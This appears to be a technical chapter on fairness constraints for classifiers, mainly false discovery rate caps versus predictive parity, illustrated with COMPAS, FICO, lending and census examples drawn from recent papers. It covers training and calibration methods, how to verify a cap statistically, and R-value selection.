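When selection is a burden, such as detention, raising a group's false discovery rate means imposing the burden on more people who don't deserve it. Baumann and colleagues show this with ProPublica's Broward County data. They trained their own model to estimate each defendant's risk of reoffending, with 69% accuracy. They compared white defendants, 40% of whom reoffended, with all other defendants, 49% of whom did, and calculated the best detention rules for judges who weigh mistakes differently.

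A judge who regards detaining someone harmless and releasing a reoffender as equally bad would use a cut-off of 0.50. Equalising precision changes this only slightly, to 0.52 for white defendants and 0.49 for other defendants. A judge who regards wrongful detention as ten times as bad as other mistakes would use 0.85. Precision is already 92% in both groups at that cut-off, so equalising it requires almost no change to the cut-off.

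In the third case, a judge scores each release of a person who reoffends at −10, each wrongful detention at −1 and each correct decision at +1. Without a fairness constraint, the cut-off is 0.15, and precision is 42% for white defendants and 50% for non-white defendants.

| | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off without a constraint | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| FDR without a constraint | 58% | 50% |
| Cut-off with equal FDRs | 0.27 | 0.05 |
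| FDR with equal FDRs | 51% | 51% |
| FOR with equal FDRs | 18% | 3% |

Under the equalised rule, the judge releases a white defendant with a 20% risk of reoffending but jails a non-white defendant with a 6% risk. The reported rates imply that the judge would detain about 70% of white defendants and nearly all non-white defendants. If the non-white group were much smaller, the best rule would be to release that group's *most* dangerous members instead.

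A 51% cap would also raise the cut-off for white defendants to 0.27, but it would leave the cut-off for non-white defendants at 0.15. It would therefore protect as many white defendants from wrongful detention as parity does, without jailing any additional people.

A cut-off of 0.15 already leads the judge to detain more than 90% of each group, so this case is too extreme to show what a real court would do. It does show that a rule adopted for fairness can increase the burden on the disadvantaged group without making any decision about its members more accurate. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, counts such results among the cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

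The three cases also weaken Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. With one cut-off for everyone, the same model satisfies parity almost exactly at 0.85 but misses it by eight percentage points at 0.15. Equal precision at the cut-off Northpointe's customers used therefore does not show that the score has equal precision at other cut-offs.

### When threshold rules remain optimal

Zeng and colleagues identify a condition under which these problems can't arise. Let c be the cut-off the decision-maker would use without a fairness constraint. The condition is

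lowest precision of any group at cut-off c ≥ highest base rate of any group.

If this condition holds, every optimal rule under predictive parity is a threshold rule. The condition ensures that the selected members of each group are, on average, at least as good prospects as the average member of any group. The bank then has no reason to lower the common precision below a group's base rate, where it could benefit from refusing that group's best applicants.

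The condition holds whenever no base rate exceeds c, because everyone selected has a score of at least c. An agency that investigates claimants only when fraud is more likely than not will meet it if fraudsters are a minority in every group. Zeng and colleagues expect it to hold in lending too, because a default costs much more than a repaid loan earns, so c is high. But repayment rates can also be very high, and the condition fails if, for example, 98% of one group would repay and 96% of the bank's borrowers in another group do.

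Threshold rules can be optimal even when the condition fails. Population 1 satisfies the condition, since its lowest precision is 63% and its highest base rate is 60%. Populations 2 and 3 both fail it, with a lowest precision of 51%, but threshold rules are suboptimal only in population 3. This is because group 1 is small in population 3, so the bank loses little by choosing badly within that group.

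A second theorem from Zeng and colleagues covers the case where a large group's precision at c is below a small group's base rate, and some of the large group's members have scores above c but below the cut-off that would raise its precision to that base rate. The bank would have to refuse these members if it used threshold rules in both groups. The theorem shows that if the large group makes up a big enough share of the population, no optimal rule under parity is a threshold rule.

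The theorem sets a very cautious threshold for the large group's share of the population. For the score distributions in population 3, it guarantees the result only when that share is above 99.5%, yet Baumann and colleagues found that the best rule refused the top scorers when the share was 91%. Decision-makers therefore can't assume that a share below the threshold rules out this outcome.

When the condition holds, requiring equal precision can reduce accuracy very little. In a simulation by Zeng and colleagues with base rates of 20% and 60%, it lowered the highest achievable accuracy from 78.1% to 77.8%. They also checked the condition for 27 attributes, such as having bangs, in a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces, with men and women as the groups. Only "Young" violated it. Their algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, checks the condition after a model has learned the scores. If the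 condition holds, the algorithm adjusts each group's cut-off. Otherwise, it recommends another fairness measure.

### Equal false omission rates as well

Sufficiency requires equal false omission rates as well as equal false discovery rates, and usually only one group can then have a plain threshold. When the bank in the previous section's example lends up to a 20% cap on the false discovery rate in both groups, 30% of the people it refuses in A would have repaid, compared with 28.7% in B. To make these rates equal without changing the false discovery rates, the bank has to refuse more applicants in B who would have repaid.

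The bank can do this by lending to only 74% of the people in B who qualify, chosen by lottery. The false discovery rate in B stays at 20%, and the false omission rate rises to 30%. But out of 3,000 applicants, the bank now makes 200 loans in B instead of 270, and nobody in A benefits. Baumann and colleagues prove that any optimal rule under sufficiency involves unfairness of this kind in all but one of the groups, if a solution exists at all.

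Their proof assumes that scores take every value between 0 and 1, but many real scores take only a limited number of values. Benger and Ligett solve the problem for such scores geometrically. They plot precision p on the horizontal axis and the false omission rate q on the vertical axis, and mark every pair that a group's scores can produce.

A group's base rate π restricts these pairs, because π = s × p + (1 − s) × q. For a given selection rate s, the possible pairs lie on a straight line through (π, π). Selecting people at random gives that point, because the selected and the refused are then equally likely to have Y = 1. A threshold rule gives the far end of the line, where precision is the highest and the false omission rate the lowest possible at that selection rate. Mixing the threshold rule with a lottery gives the points in between.

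Drawing these lines for every selection rate fills in a region for the group, with the threshold rules along its outer edge. A rule can satisfy sufficiency only at a point that lies in every group's region. The best of these points is on the edge of the regions' overlap. It is usually on the edge of one group's region but inside the other's, so the bank can use a threshold in the first group but has to add randomness in the second. Sometimes the bank also needs a lottery among people with the same score in the first group.

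Benger and Ligett applied the method to FICO credit scores for white and Black Americans, where Y = 1 means a person does not default.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Precision before | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Precision after | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| FOR before | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| FOR after | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 0.882 to 0.868, but the rates in the table imply that the share of Black applicants selected fell by at least 13 percentage points. A 9% cap on the false discovery rate would have required the same cut, because the new rule for Black applicants is a threshold rule with a precision of 0.91.

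White applicants' precision was already 0.91, so a 9% cap on the false discovery rate would have left their decisions unchanged, at least to the two decimal places reported. Sufficiency also requires their false omission rate to match the higher rate among Black applicants, so the new rule rejects some white applicants whom a threshold would accept. As a result, the bank makes fewer good loans to white applicants without making any more to Black applicants.

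The loss of accuracy can be smaller when the groups are more alike. On Californian census data, with sex as the group and high income as the outcome, the method reduced accuracy only from 0.819 to 0.817. On new cases, the average gap between men and women was about half a percentage point in precision and slightly less in the false omission rate. Adding groups makes sufficiency harder to achieve, since all the groups' regions must share a common point. Benger and Ligett suggest that with many groups it may be better to minimise the gaps than to insist on removing them.

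### The gaps a cap leaves

Supporters of equal rates can reply that a cap ignores differences between groups when both groups' rates are below it. A 50% cap allows a benefits agency to be wrong in 10% of its investigations of citizens and 48% of its investigations of immigrants. If an honest immigrant under investigation complains of unequal treatment, saying that the rate is below 50% doesn't answer the complaint. The reply is strongest for egalitarians, who will object to any gap, however low both rates are.

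But even people who dislike the gap may find equal rates a poor remedy. Suppose the bank with payoffs of 200 and −500 lends to two equal-sized groups, A and B. Without a constraint, it uses a cut-off of 0.714 for both.

| Rule | FDR (A, B) | Selected (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, or a 20% cap | 14.3%, 19.0% | 28.6%, 8.2% |
| 15% cap | 14.3%, 15.0% | 28.6%, 5.1% |
| 10% cap | 10.0%, 10.0% | 20.0%, 2.3% |
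| Equal FDRs, at the bank's best common rate | 15.3%, 15.3% | 30.5%, 5.2% |

A 20% cap leaves a gap of nearly five percentage points, which supports the reply. Predictive parity removes the gap, but the bank then makes unprofitable loans in A and refuses more than a third of the people in B who would otherwise have got one. B, which had the higher false discovery rate, gets fewer loans, even though the bank was using the same cut-off for everyone.

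A tighter cap also closes the gap, without ever giving the bank a reason to make its selections in A worse. The two groups' rates are equal when both reach the cap, so in that case Rava and colleagues can aim to control and equalise the rates with the same constraint.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, defend this approach for fairness measures in general. They propose "minimum rate constraints", which require every group to reach a minimum selection rate, precision or true positive rate. A minimum precision of 1 − α is the same as a cap of α. Under such a constraint, the decision-maker gains nothing by making one group worse off unless this is necessary to make another better off.

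Researchers compared the two approaches on a standard dataset for predicting who has a high income. Requiring equal selection rates for men and women lowered the rate for men. When they instead required a minimum rate for each sex, raising the minimum increased the women's rate until it matched the men's, and then increased both together. They conclude that a minimum can be chosen to match any level of equality that an equality constraint achieves, though usually with lower accuracy.

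The experiments covered selection rates and true negative rates, and their conclusion doesn't fully carry over to precision. In a group without high scores, tightening the cap can exclude everyone instead of equalising the group's rate. Raising precision also usually means selecting fewer people. Mittelstadt and colleagues call their approach "levelling up", but applicants in group B probably wouldn't describe a 10% cap that way, because it cuts their chance of a loan from 8.2% to 2.3%.

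Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that making one group worse off is sometimes justified. It may remove an entrenched advantage, as when a college with a limited budget cuts spending on men's sport to fund women's. It may also be a protest, as when officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support.

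Neither justification fits a bank that refuses the safest applicants in one group to match the default rate in another. The refused applicants' loans don't go to anyone else, and an unexplained refusal is a weak protest. The case for making a group worse off would be stronger if the number of loans were fixed, because each refusal would then free a loan for someone else. Even then, the bank would have no fairness reason to refuse the safest people in a group before the riskiest.

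One compromise is to require both equal rates and a threshold rule in each group. This would stop the bank in population 3 from refusing its best applicants. But the bank in population 2 could still lend to people with a 10% chance of repaying, and the judge could still jail people with a 6% risk of reoffending, because both already use threshold rules.

A better compromise is to allow the gap to close only by lowering the higher false discovery rate. For groups A and B, this amounts to a cap of 14.3%, the rate in A when the bank has no constraint. Lending to A stays the same, but the share of B that receives loans falls from 8.2% to 4.6%, so equality still hurts the group it might be expected to help. If the positive decision were a police search, the same change would nearly halve searches in B without adding any in A, but the police would catch fewer offenders in B.

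## Training a classifier under the constraint

A bank with a calibrated score for every applicant can cap the false discovery rate by raising each group's cut-off until the share of approved borrowers who default is low enough. Training a classifier to meet the cap directly, or to meet it along with other fairness criteria, is harder. Early methods for fair classification could equalize selection rates and false positive rates, but Zafar and colleagues left false discovery rates as an open problem.

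### A ratio with a moving denominator

In the invented parole example, 500 women would succeed on parole and the algorithm flags 200 of them. The 500 is fixed before the algorithm flags anyone, so flagging one more woman who would succeed always raises the false positive rate by 1/500. Flagging a woman who would fail leaves the rate unchanged.

The denominator of the false discovery rate is the number of women flagged, which the algorithm determines. If the rate is 40%, one more wrong flag raises it to 40.1% when the algorithm has already flagged 500 women, but to 45.5% when it has flagged only ten. A correct flag lowers the rate by an amount that also depends on how many women the algorithm has flagged.

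Celis and colleagues sort fairness measures by this property. The selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are linear, because each is an average of the classifier's decisions over a fixed set of people. The false discovery rate is linear-fractional, meaning that it is one linear expression divided by another. For group a,

FDRₐ = (1 − πₐ)FPRₐ / [πₐTPRₐ + (1 − πₐ)FPRₐ].

The false discovery rate's denominator is the group's selection rate, which depends on the classifier. A widely used training framework by Agarwal and colleagues (2018) accepts only constraints on averages over events that don't depend on the classifier, so it doesn't support the false discovery rate, as Celis and Keswani also note.

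### Clearing the denominator

With a fixed cap, the difficulty largely disappears. Multiplying FDRₐ ≤ α by the selection rate and rearranging gives

(1 − α)(1 − πₐ)FPRₐ ≤ απₐTPRₐ,

which is linear in the classifier's decisions. If two classifiers meet the cap, then so does a lottery that uses each of them half the time. The classifiers that meet the cap therefore form a convex set, and finding the most accurate of them is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.

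If parity requires equal false discovery rates across groups without fixing their level, a lottery between two classifiers that satisfy parity can violate it. Suppose one classifier selects ten people from each group, with one mistake in each, so both rates are 10%. Another selects ten people from group A with four mistakes and 30 from group B with 12, so both rates are 40%. Choosing between them by coin flip selects, on average, ten people from A with 2.5 mistakes and 20 from B with 6.5, so the rates are 25% and 32.5%. The lottery and both classifiers still meet a 40% cap.

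A training algorithm that improves a classifier in small steps can get stuck on a problem like this, because moving gradually from one fair classifier to a better one may require passing through unfair ones. The usual remedy is to fix the common level, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat for other levels.

Under this form of the constraint, a classifier that selects nobody satisfies any cap on the false discovery rate, and even a requirement that the rate lie between 19% and 25%. Maximising accuracy doesn't always rule out such a classifier. If no benefit claimant has more than a 50% chance of committing fraud, the most accurate fraud classifier selects nobody.

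### Searching over intervals

With a cap, Celis and colleagues have only one linear problem to solve. They attach a penalty to each group's constraint. With no constraint, the most accurate classifier selects everyone whose score η is above 0.5. With a cap, and if the classifier may use group membership, it selects a member of group a when

η − 0.5 + μₐ(η − (1 − α)) > 0.

The penalty weight μₐ is zero if the group meets the cap without a penalty, and otherwise just large enough to bring the group's false discovery rate down to α. Solving for η gives a cut-off of (0.5 + μₐ(1 − α)) / (1 + μₐ).

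In the earlier lending example, scores in group A are evenly spread and high scores are rarer in group B. A 20% cap requires a weight of 0.5 in group A and 2 in group B, which gives cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7 respectively.

Celis and colleagues also derive how much a constraint reduces accuracy. The loss is twice the average distance between the score and 0.5, with people whose decision doesn't change counted as zero. Without a cap, accuracy is 75% in both groups. The cap lowers it by one percentage point in A and by 2.9 points in B. It also reduces the share of applicants who receive loans from 50% to 40% in A and from 25% to 9% in B. These refusals lower accuracy only slightly because an applicant with a score of 0.6 is only slightly more likely to repay than to default.

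A minimum selection rate is easy to add to this method because the selection rate is linear. It requires one more constraint per group, with a penalty that lowers the group's cut-off instead of raising it.

Limiting the ratio between groups' false discovery rates takes more work. Suppose the lowest rate must be at least 0.8 times the highest. The algorithm divides the possible rates into overlapping intervals, such as 19% to 25%, and requires every group's rate to lie in the same one. With a step of 0.01, it solves 80 linear problems and keeps the most accurate classifier. The lowest rate can fall short of 0.8 times the highest by at most 0.01. Limiting the ratio of selection rates as well means solving a problem for every pair of intervals, or 6,400 problems. A bank that also caps the false discovery rate can skip the intervals that extend above the cap.

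The researchers tested the method on the Adult dataset, which has income records for 45,222 people. They used sex as the group and an income above $50,000 as the outcome, and averaged results over five random splits into training and test data. The last column below is an estimate that combines their ratios for incorrect and correct selections.

| Ratio constrained | Accuracy | Selection rate ratio | FDR ratio | Implied FDRs for the two sexes |
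|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0.33 | 0.84 | 27%, 32% |
| FDR | 83% | 0.32 | 0.85 | 28%, 33% |
| Selection rate | 77% | 0.89 | 0.46 | 34%, 74% |
| Both | 44% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 61%, 87% |

Constraining the false discovery rate (FDR) alone changed almost nothing, because the unconstrained rates were already close. A method by Zafar and colleagues that targets false positive rates did about as well, with 85% accuracy and an FDR ratio of 0.80.

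Constraining both ratios produced a classifier less accurate than a coin toss. It brought the two false discovery rates closer together than the constraint on selection alone did, but it was wrong about most of the people it selected from each sex, so a 50% cap on the false discovery rate would have ruled it out.

The results on smaller datasets were mixed. On German Credit, which covers about 1,000 borrowers, the method reached an FDR ratio of 0.99 between men and women, compared with about 0.85 for the best alternative. On COMPAS, it reached only 0.80 between Black and white defendants, while a rival method designed to equalise error rates reached 0.98. (A figure caption in the paper gives the advantage on COMPAS to the authors' own method, which contradicts these numbers.)

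Celis and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to their model of the data, which assumed bell-shaped distributions that fitted poorly. Their theory allows for such errors, but the size of the allowance depends on the largest error in any group's rate under *any* classifier. This includes classifiers that select only a handful of people, for which the model's estimates of false discovery rates may be badly wrong. A selection floor would exclude those classifiers and make the guarantee more useful.

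### Matching precision with cut-offs

FairBayes-DPP, the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues, avoids the non-convex problem by leaving fairness out of the training of the model. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate each person's score, using group membership as an input.
2. Check the condition under which threshold rules are optimal, and stop if it fails.
3. Choose a cut-off for one group and calculate its precision.
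4. Find the cut-off in every other group that gives the same precision.
5. Repeat for other cut-offs in the first group, and keep the set with the lowest cost of errors.

Precision generally rises with the cut-off, so the algorithm can find the matching cut-offs quickly by repeatedly halving the range it searches. A version for a cap would be even simpler, because it would not need to match precision across groups.

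The algorithm never sets a cut-off above the highest score in a group, so it always selects at least one person and never divides by zero. But if it selects only one person, the measured precision is either 0% or 100%. A proper minimum selection rate would restrict the search to cut-offs that select at least a share λ of each group.

Zeng and colleagues measure unfairness by adding up the distances between each group's precision and the overall precision. In their simulation with base rates of 20% and 60%, FairBayes-DPP reduced this sum from 0.113 to 0.038 on 5,000 test cases. When both base rates were 20%, the true sum was zero, but the measured sum was 0.049 with the algorithm and 0.046 without it. Much of the 0.038 in the first case may therefore have been sampling noise.

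The algorithm also narrowed the gaps on Adult and COMPAS with almost no loss of accuracy. On the face photographs, it reduced the summed gap between men and women from 0.069 to 0.007 for predicting "bangs" and from 0.169 to 0.075 for "attractive". The only comparison was with a model trained without a fairness constraint, so these results don't show whether FairBayes-DPP is better than other fair methods.

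### Choosing a point for each group

Jiang and Dobriban also start from a trained model, but they choose error rates before they choose cut-offs. For each group, they plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off to get the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A lottery between two cut-offs gives a point on the straight line between their points on the curve. The points the bank can reach this way fill the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it.

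The problem then has only two unknowns per group, however complicated the model. A cap becomes a straight line through the origin of the plot, and the bank must stay on or above it:

TPRₐ ≥ [(1 − α)(1 − πₐ) / (απₐ)] × FPRₐ.

For a 20% cap on the false discovery rate, the slope is 4 in group A and 8 in group B. In each group, the share of repayers the bank approves must be at least that many times the share of defaulters it approves. The line is steeper for B because a larger share of its members would default.

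The origin, where the bank lends to nobody, always meets the cap. A selection floor excludes the origin by adding a second linear constraint, πₐTPRₐ + (1 − πₐ)FPRₐ ≥ λ. If no point in the hull satisfies both constraints, the cap and floor are incompatible for that score.

Jiang and Dobriban equalise precision approximately by fixing a central value and requiring every group's precision to lie within half the tolerance of that value. For example, with a central value of 70% and a tolerance of five percentage points, each group's precision must lie between 67.5% and 72.5%. They solve a linear program for each of 1,000 central values and keep the most accurate solution. The same method can also limit differences in selection rates and error rates, since those limits are already linear.

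The implementation keeps the denominator positive with a lower bound of 10⁻⁷ on each group's false positive rate. This bound does almost nothing to stop a group's selection rate from falling close to zero.

The last step turns the chosen points into decisions. If a point lies on the edge of the hull, the bank uses one cut-off or picks at random between two neighbouring ones. If the point lies inside, the bank needs extra randomness, which it can add by ignoring the score for a random share of applicants or by overturning some approvals and refusals at random. A cap and a floor never make this extra randomness necessary, but requiring similar error rates across groups often does, because the bank may have to make worse decisions in the group it can predict better.

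When no solution exists, the algorithm loosens all the tolerances by the same factor until one does. This may be reasonable when the goal is approximate parity, but a regulator who set a cap to protect people from wrongful detention would probably rather be told that the cap can't be met.

### Adjusting penalties during training

The methods so far work with estimated probabilities or a finished model. Another approach builds the constraint into training, which suits large neural networks. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) describes one version for constraints on how often a model makes each prediction in different parts of the data. It mentions minimum precision as an example. A cap of α on a group's false discovery rate requires that (1 − α) times the group's false positives not exceed α times its true positives.

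Training alternates between two steps. One updates the model to reduce its errors plus a weighted penalty for exceeding the false discovery rate limit. The other raises the penalty weight when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is below the limit. Training can also include a floor on the selection rate as another constraint with its own weight.

A yes-or-no decision doesn't change smoothly as the model changes, so the algorithm counts each person's chance of selection as a partial selection. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance to 100 people, ten of whom should not be selected, and a 60% chance to another 100, 40 of whom should not be selected. The smoothed count has 150 selections and 33 mistakes, a rate of 22%. A classifier that selects everyone above 50% would select all 200 people with 50 mistakes, and this 25% rate would exceed a 23% cap that the model had met in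 training.

Yaghini and colleagues add random noise during training to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much the trained model can depend on any one person's record. They consider only inequality constraints, because exact equality is generally impossible under differential privacy, so their method suits a cap on the false discovery rate better than it suits predictive parity. Their experiments cover selection rates, false negative rates and equalised error rates.

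Celis and Keswani train the classifier against an adversary instead of using fixed penalties. In their basic version, the adversary is a second model that learns to predict people's group from the classifier's output, while the classifier learns to be accurate and to make that prediction harder. If an update for accuracy would also make the groups easier to tell apart, the algorithm removes the part of the update that does so. Celis and Keswani also extend the approach to parity of false discovery rates.

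### Four criteria at once

A classifier cannot equalize every criterion exactly across groups whose base rates differ. Jiang and Dobriban therefore tested how much accuracy a classifier loses if the groups only have to be within five percentage points of each other on selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision.

The experiments used COMPAS data on 5,278 Black and white defendants, and ACSIncome, a set of 1,664,500 American census records where the outcome is an income above $50,000. In each of 50 runs with different random seeds, a small neural network was trained on 30% of each dataset, and the fairness method was fitted on 35% and tested on the rest. The table gives accuracy and the largest gap between groups, in percentage points, both averaged over the 50 runs.

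| Data and groups | Constraint | Accuracy | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | Precision | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, two races | None | 68% | 28 | 27 | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| | Four gaps | 61% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| ACSIncome, two sexes | None | 79% | 17 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| | Four gaps | 75% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| ACSIncome, five races | None | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
| | Four gaps | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

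The loss in accuracy ranges from four to ten percentage points. Little of it seems to come from a poor choice of method, since an "oracle" that used the test data to pick the best error rates was at most one point more accurate. Although positive decisions became more equally reliable across groups, the gap in false omission rates (the share of negative decisions that are wrong), which the constraints did not cover, grew by at least eight points in every case.

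On COMPAS, the method kept the precision gap at seven points while closing the other gaps. A method that only evened out selection rates lost just one point of accuracy but widened the precision gap to 15 points.

Jiang and Dobriban count a tolerance as met if it lies within two standard deviations of the average gap, which makes it easier for methods with erratic results to pass. The algorithm of Celis and colleagues passes on COMPAS with average gaps of four to six points, but the standard deviations are 16 to 19 points and its accuracy is 50%. On ACSIncome with two sexes, the same algorithm keeps its full 79% accuracy but leaves gaps of 11 points in both selection rates and precision.

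Jiang and Dobriban report "interventions" in 6% of decisions for COMPAS and 3% for ACSIncome with five races. These figures include only decisions changed by the extra randomness after the cut-offs have moved, not those changed by moving the cut-offs. Accuracy on ACSIncome fell by ten points, so at least 10% of the original decisions must have changed.

Tolerances in percentage points also become easier to meet as selection rates fall. If the bank in the lending example lends to 3.5% of group A and 1% of group B, the gaps are 2.5 points in the selection rate, 4.1 in the true positive rate, less than 0.1 in the false positive rate and 4.9 in precision. The bank meets all four tolerances even though it has almost stopped lending and members of A are three and a half times as likely as members of B to get a loan. Maximising accuracy discourages this outcome, but a minimum selection rate would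 rule it out. The published tables give the gaps between groups but not each classifier's selection rates.

Replacing some of the criteria considerably changes the effect on accuracy and selection rates. In another experiment, Jiang and Dobriban allowed gaps of ten points in the true positive rate, precision and the false omission rate. Accuracy fell from 68% to 65% on COMPAS. With five racial groups on ACSIncome, it fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in selection rates doubled to 48 points. Even then, the algorithm had to loosen the tolerances in two-thirds of the runs, usually only slightly.

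Earlier, Bell and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Possibility of Fairness* that classifiers meeting several approximate fairness criteria can exist in principle. Jiang and Dobriban object that the argument assumes a classifier can assign any pattern of decisions to the test cases. A real classifier has only the information in people's files. Jiang and Dobriban also object that the argument involves adjusting features of the population that a decision-maker usually can't control.

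In *Pushing the Limits of Fairness Impossibility*, Hsu and colleagues (2022) built a working method that randomly changes a small number of a model's decisions. According to Jiang and Dobriban, the method effectively fixes each group's cut-off at that group's median score, which can prevent it from reaching the best combination of error rates. In Jiang and Dobriban's COMPAS test, it lowered accuracy to 63% but reduced the gap in selection rates only from 28 points to 26. The test may understate the method's potential, because its software sometimes returned invalid probabilities that Jiang and Dobriban had to rescale.

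### Using group membership to decide

FairBayes-DPP and the method of Jiang and Dobriban both set a separate cut-off for each group, so they require each person's group at the moment of decision. Using group membership this way can be unlawful, as with cut-offs by race or sex on American employment tests, or impractical, as for a lender that doesn't record its applicants' race.

Celis and colleagues solve the problem both with and without group membership as an input to the classifier. In the version without it, two people with identical files always receive the same decision. The developer still needs group labels in the training data to calculate each group's false discovery rate.

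Leaving group membership out of the decision doesn't remove group from the calculation. With a cap of α, the classifier selects a person with file x when

η(x) − 0.5 + Σₐ μₐ P(A = a | x)(ηₐ(x) − (1 − α)) > 0,

where ηₐ(x) is the chance that Y = 1 for a member of group a with that file. Each group's penalty now counts in proportion to the chance that someone with that file belongs to the group. If postcodes and work histories reveal everyone's group, the classifier can reproduce separate cut-offs exactly, and the ban on using membership achieves nothing.

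If the file contains only the score, a bank with a 20% cap has to use the common cut-off of 0.7. It then lends to 30% of group A instead of 40%, without making more loans to group B.

In an intermediate case, the bank can't use group membership directly but can use postcodes, which partly reveal it. Suppose half of group A lives in a district with no members of B, and the other half lives in a mixed district. The bank needs a cut-off of 0.70 in the mixed district to keep B's false discovery rate within the cap. Its loans to A there then have a false discovery rate of only 15%, so it can lower the cut-off in the other district to about 0.54 and still have a rate of 20% across the whole of A. Overall it lends to 38% of A, close to the 40% it would reach by using membership openly. However, a member of A with a score of 0.6 is approved in the other district but rejected in the mixed one.

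Celis and colleagues don't measure how much the ban lowers the selection rate on real data. The reduction will depend on how well other information predicts a person's group, and on how far apart the groups' cut-offs would be without the ban.

Group membership can also be used to improve the score itself, not just to set different cut-offs. Because COMPAS overestimated how likely women were to reoffend, its high-risk label would meet a 50% cap on the false discovery rate for men but not for women. A score that took sex into account could correct the overestimate, and a court could then apply the same cut-off to everyone. Without that information, a court using a single cut-off would have to raise it to meet the cap for women, and would detain fewer high-risk men.

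## Guaranteeing the cap on new cases

A bank that keeps its false discovery rate within a 20% cap on past loans may exceed the cap on the next thousand, because the cut-off it chose may have suited past applicants partly by luck. Statistical methods can guarantee the cap on new cases, but only on average. Checking whether a particular bank has met the cap can take a great many decisions.

### How many selections it takes to check a cap

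The precision of a measured false discovery rate depends on how many people the classifier selected, not on the group's size. If 4 of 20 selected borrowers default, the measured rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. If 40 of 200 default, the interval runs from about 15% to 26%.

These are Wilson intervals, one of two kinds that *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends for small samples. The usual formula, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can be badly misleading. If none of 20 borrowers defaults, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

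| Mistakes among the selected | 95% interval | Is a 10% cap met? | Is a 20% cap met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0–16% | unclear | yes |
| 4 of 20 | 8–42% | unclear | unclear |
| 10 of 200 | 3–9% | yes | yes |
| 40 of 200 | 15–26% | no | unclear |

Even a perfect record on 20 loans does not establish a 10% cap. That would take 35 loans without a default.

Suppose the bank keeps its default rate at 15% to leave room under a 20% cap. It needs about 250 loans in a group before the interval around a measured rate of 15% lies entirely below 20%. In group A from the lending example, where scores are evenly spread, the bank can lend to 30% of applicants at that default rate, so it needs about 830 applicants. In group B, where high scores are rarer, it can lend to only 5%, so it needs about 4,900. A cap is therefore hardest to verify in a small group with a low selection rate.

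*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites surveys showing that auditors who ignore sampling error raise false alarms and miss real harms. The audit toolbox *meval* (2025) reports a confidence interval for every measure and lets users leave out groups below a minimum size. For the false discovery rate, that minimum should apply to the number of people selected. A group of 1,000 with ten selections would pass a test of group size, but its false discovery rate would be measured on only ten people, too few for a precise estimate.

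### The average over batches

So far, the false discovery rate has described a rule applied to a whole population. Methods that guarantee a cap usually work with batches of new cases, such as a month's loan applications. Some proportion of the people selected in each batch are mistakes, and these methods limit the expected value of that proportion:

FDR = E[mistakes / max(selected, 1)].

The maximum makes an empty selection count as zero.

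This average can differ from the population rate. If a bank makes one loan in January, which defaults, and 99 in February, which are all repaid, the average monthly proportion of defaults is 50%, although only 1% of the loans defaulted. Rava and colleagues note that the two rates converge as the number of new cases in a group grows.

Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, introduced a version of the false discovery rate that averages only over batches in which the classifier selects someone. Multiplying this positive false discovery rate by the probability that a batch contains any selections gives the ordinary rate. If each month is a batch, a bank that makes no loans in nine months out of ten, and only bad loans in the tenth, has a false discovery rate of 10% and a positive false discovery rate of 100%.

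### The R-value

Rava and colleagues, who first posted their method in 2021, call it fairness-adjusted selective inference. It works with any model:

1. Split the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a model on the training set, then use it to score the calibration cases and the new cases.
3. For each new person, estimate what the false discovery rate in her group would be if the cut-off were her own score. This estimate is her R-value.
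4. Select everyone whose R-value is at most α, and leave the rest undecided.

Suppose the group has n calibration cases and m new ones. Let F be the number of those calibration cases that have Y = 0 and score at least as high as the person, and let K be the number of new cases that score at least as high, including her. Then

R = [(F + 1)/(n + 1)] / (K/m),

with a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose 3 of 99 calibration cases have Y = 0 and score at least as high as a new applicant, and 10 of 50 new applicants score at least that high. The numerator is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04, which estimates the share of the group who score that high and would default. The denominator is 10/50, or 0.20, the share of the group who score that high. Her R-value is 0.04/0.20, or 0.20, so the bank can lend to her under a 20% cap but not under a 15% cap.

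A higher score does not always give a lower R-value. If the bank lowered the cut-off slightly and took in two more applicants without passing another calibration case with Y = 0, the estimate would fall to 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. The method therefore gives each person the lowest R-value at or below her score, so the first applicant's value also falls to 0.17.

The bank applies the same limit to everyone's R-value. Rava and colleagues prefer this to a separate cut-off for each group, which they think practitioners may find confusing or even discriminatory. But the decisions are the same. With plenty of data, an R-value of 0.20 corresponds to the cut-offs of 0.6 in group A and 0.7 in group B. If restating separate cut-offs as R-values were enough to comply with a law against them, the law would be easy to evade.

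### What the theorem guarantees

Rava and colleagues prove that the expected false discovery rate in each group a is at most γₐα, where γₐ is the expected ratio of the share of the group's new cases with Y = 0 to the corresponding share of its calibration cases. The theorem requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the scores are, though a poor model leads to fewer selections.

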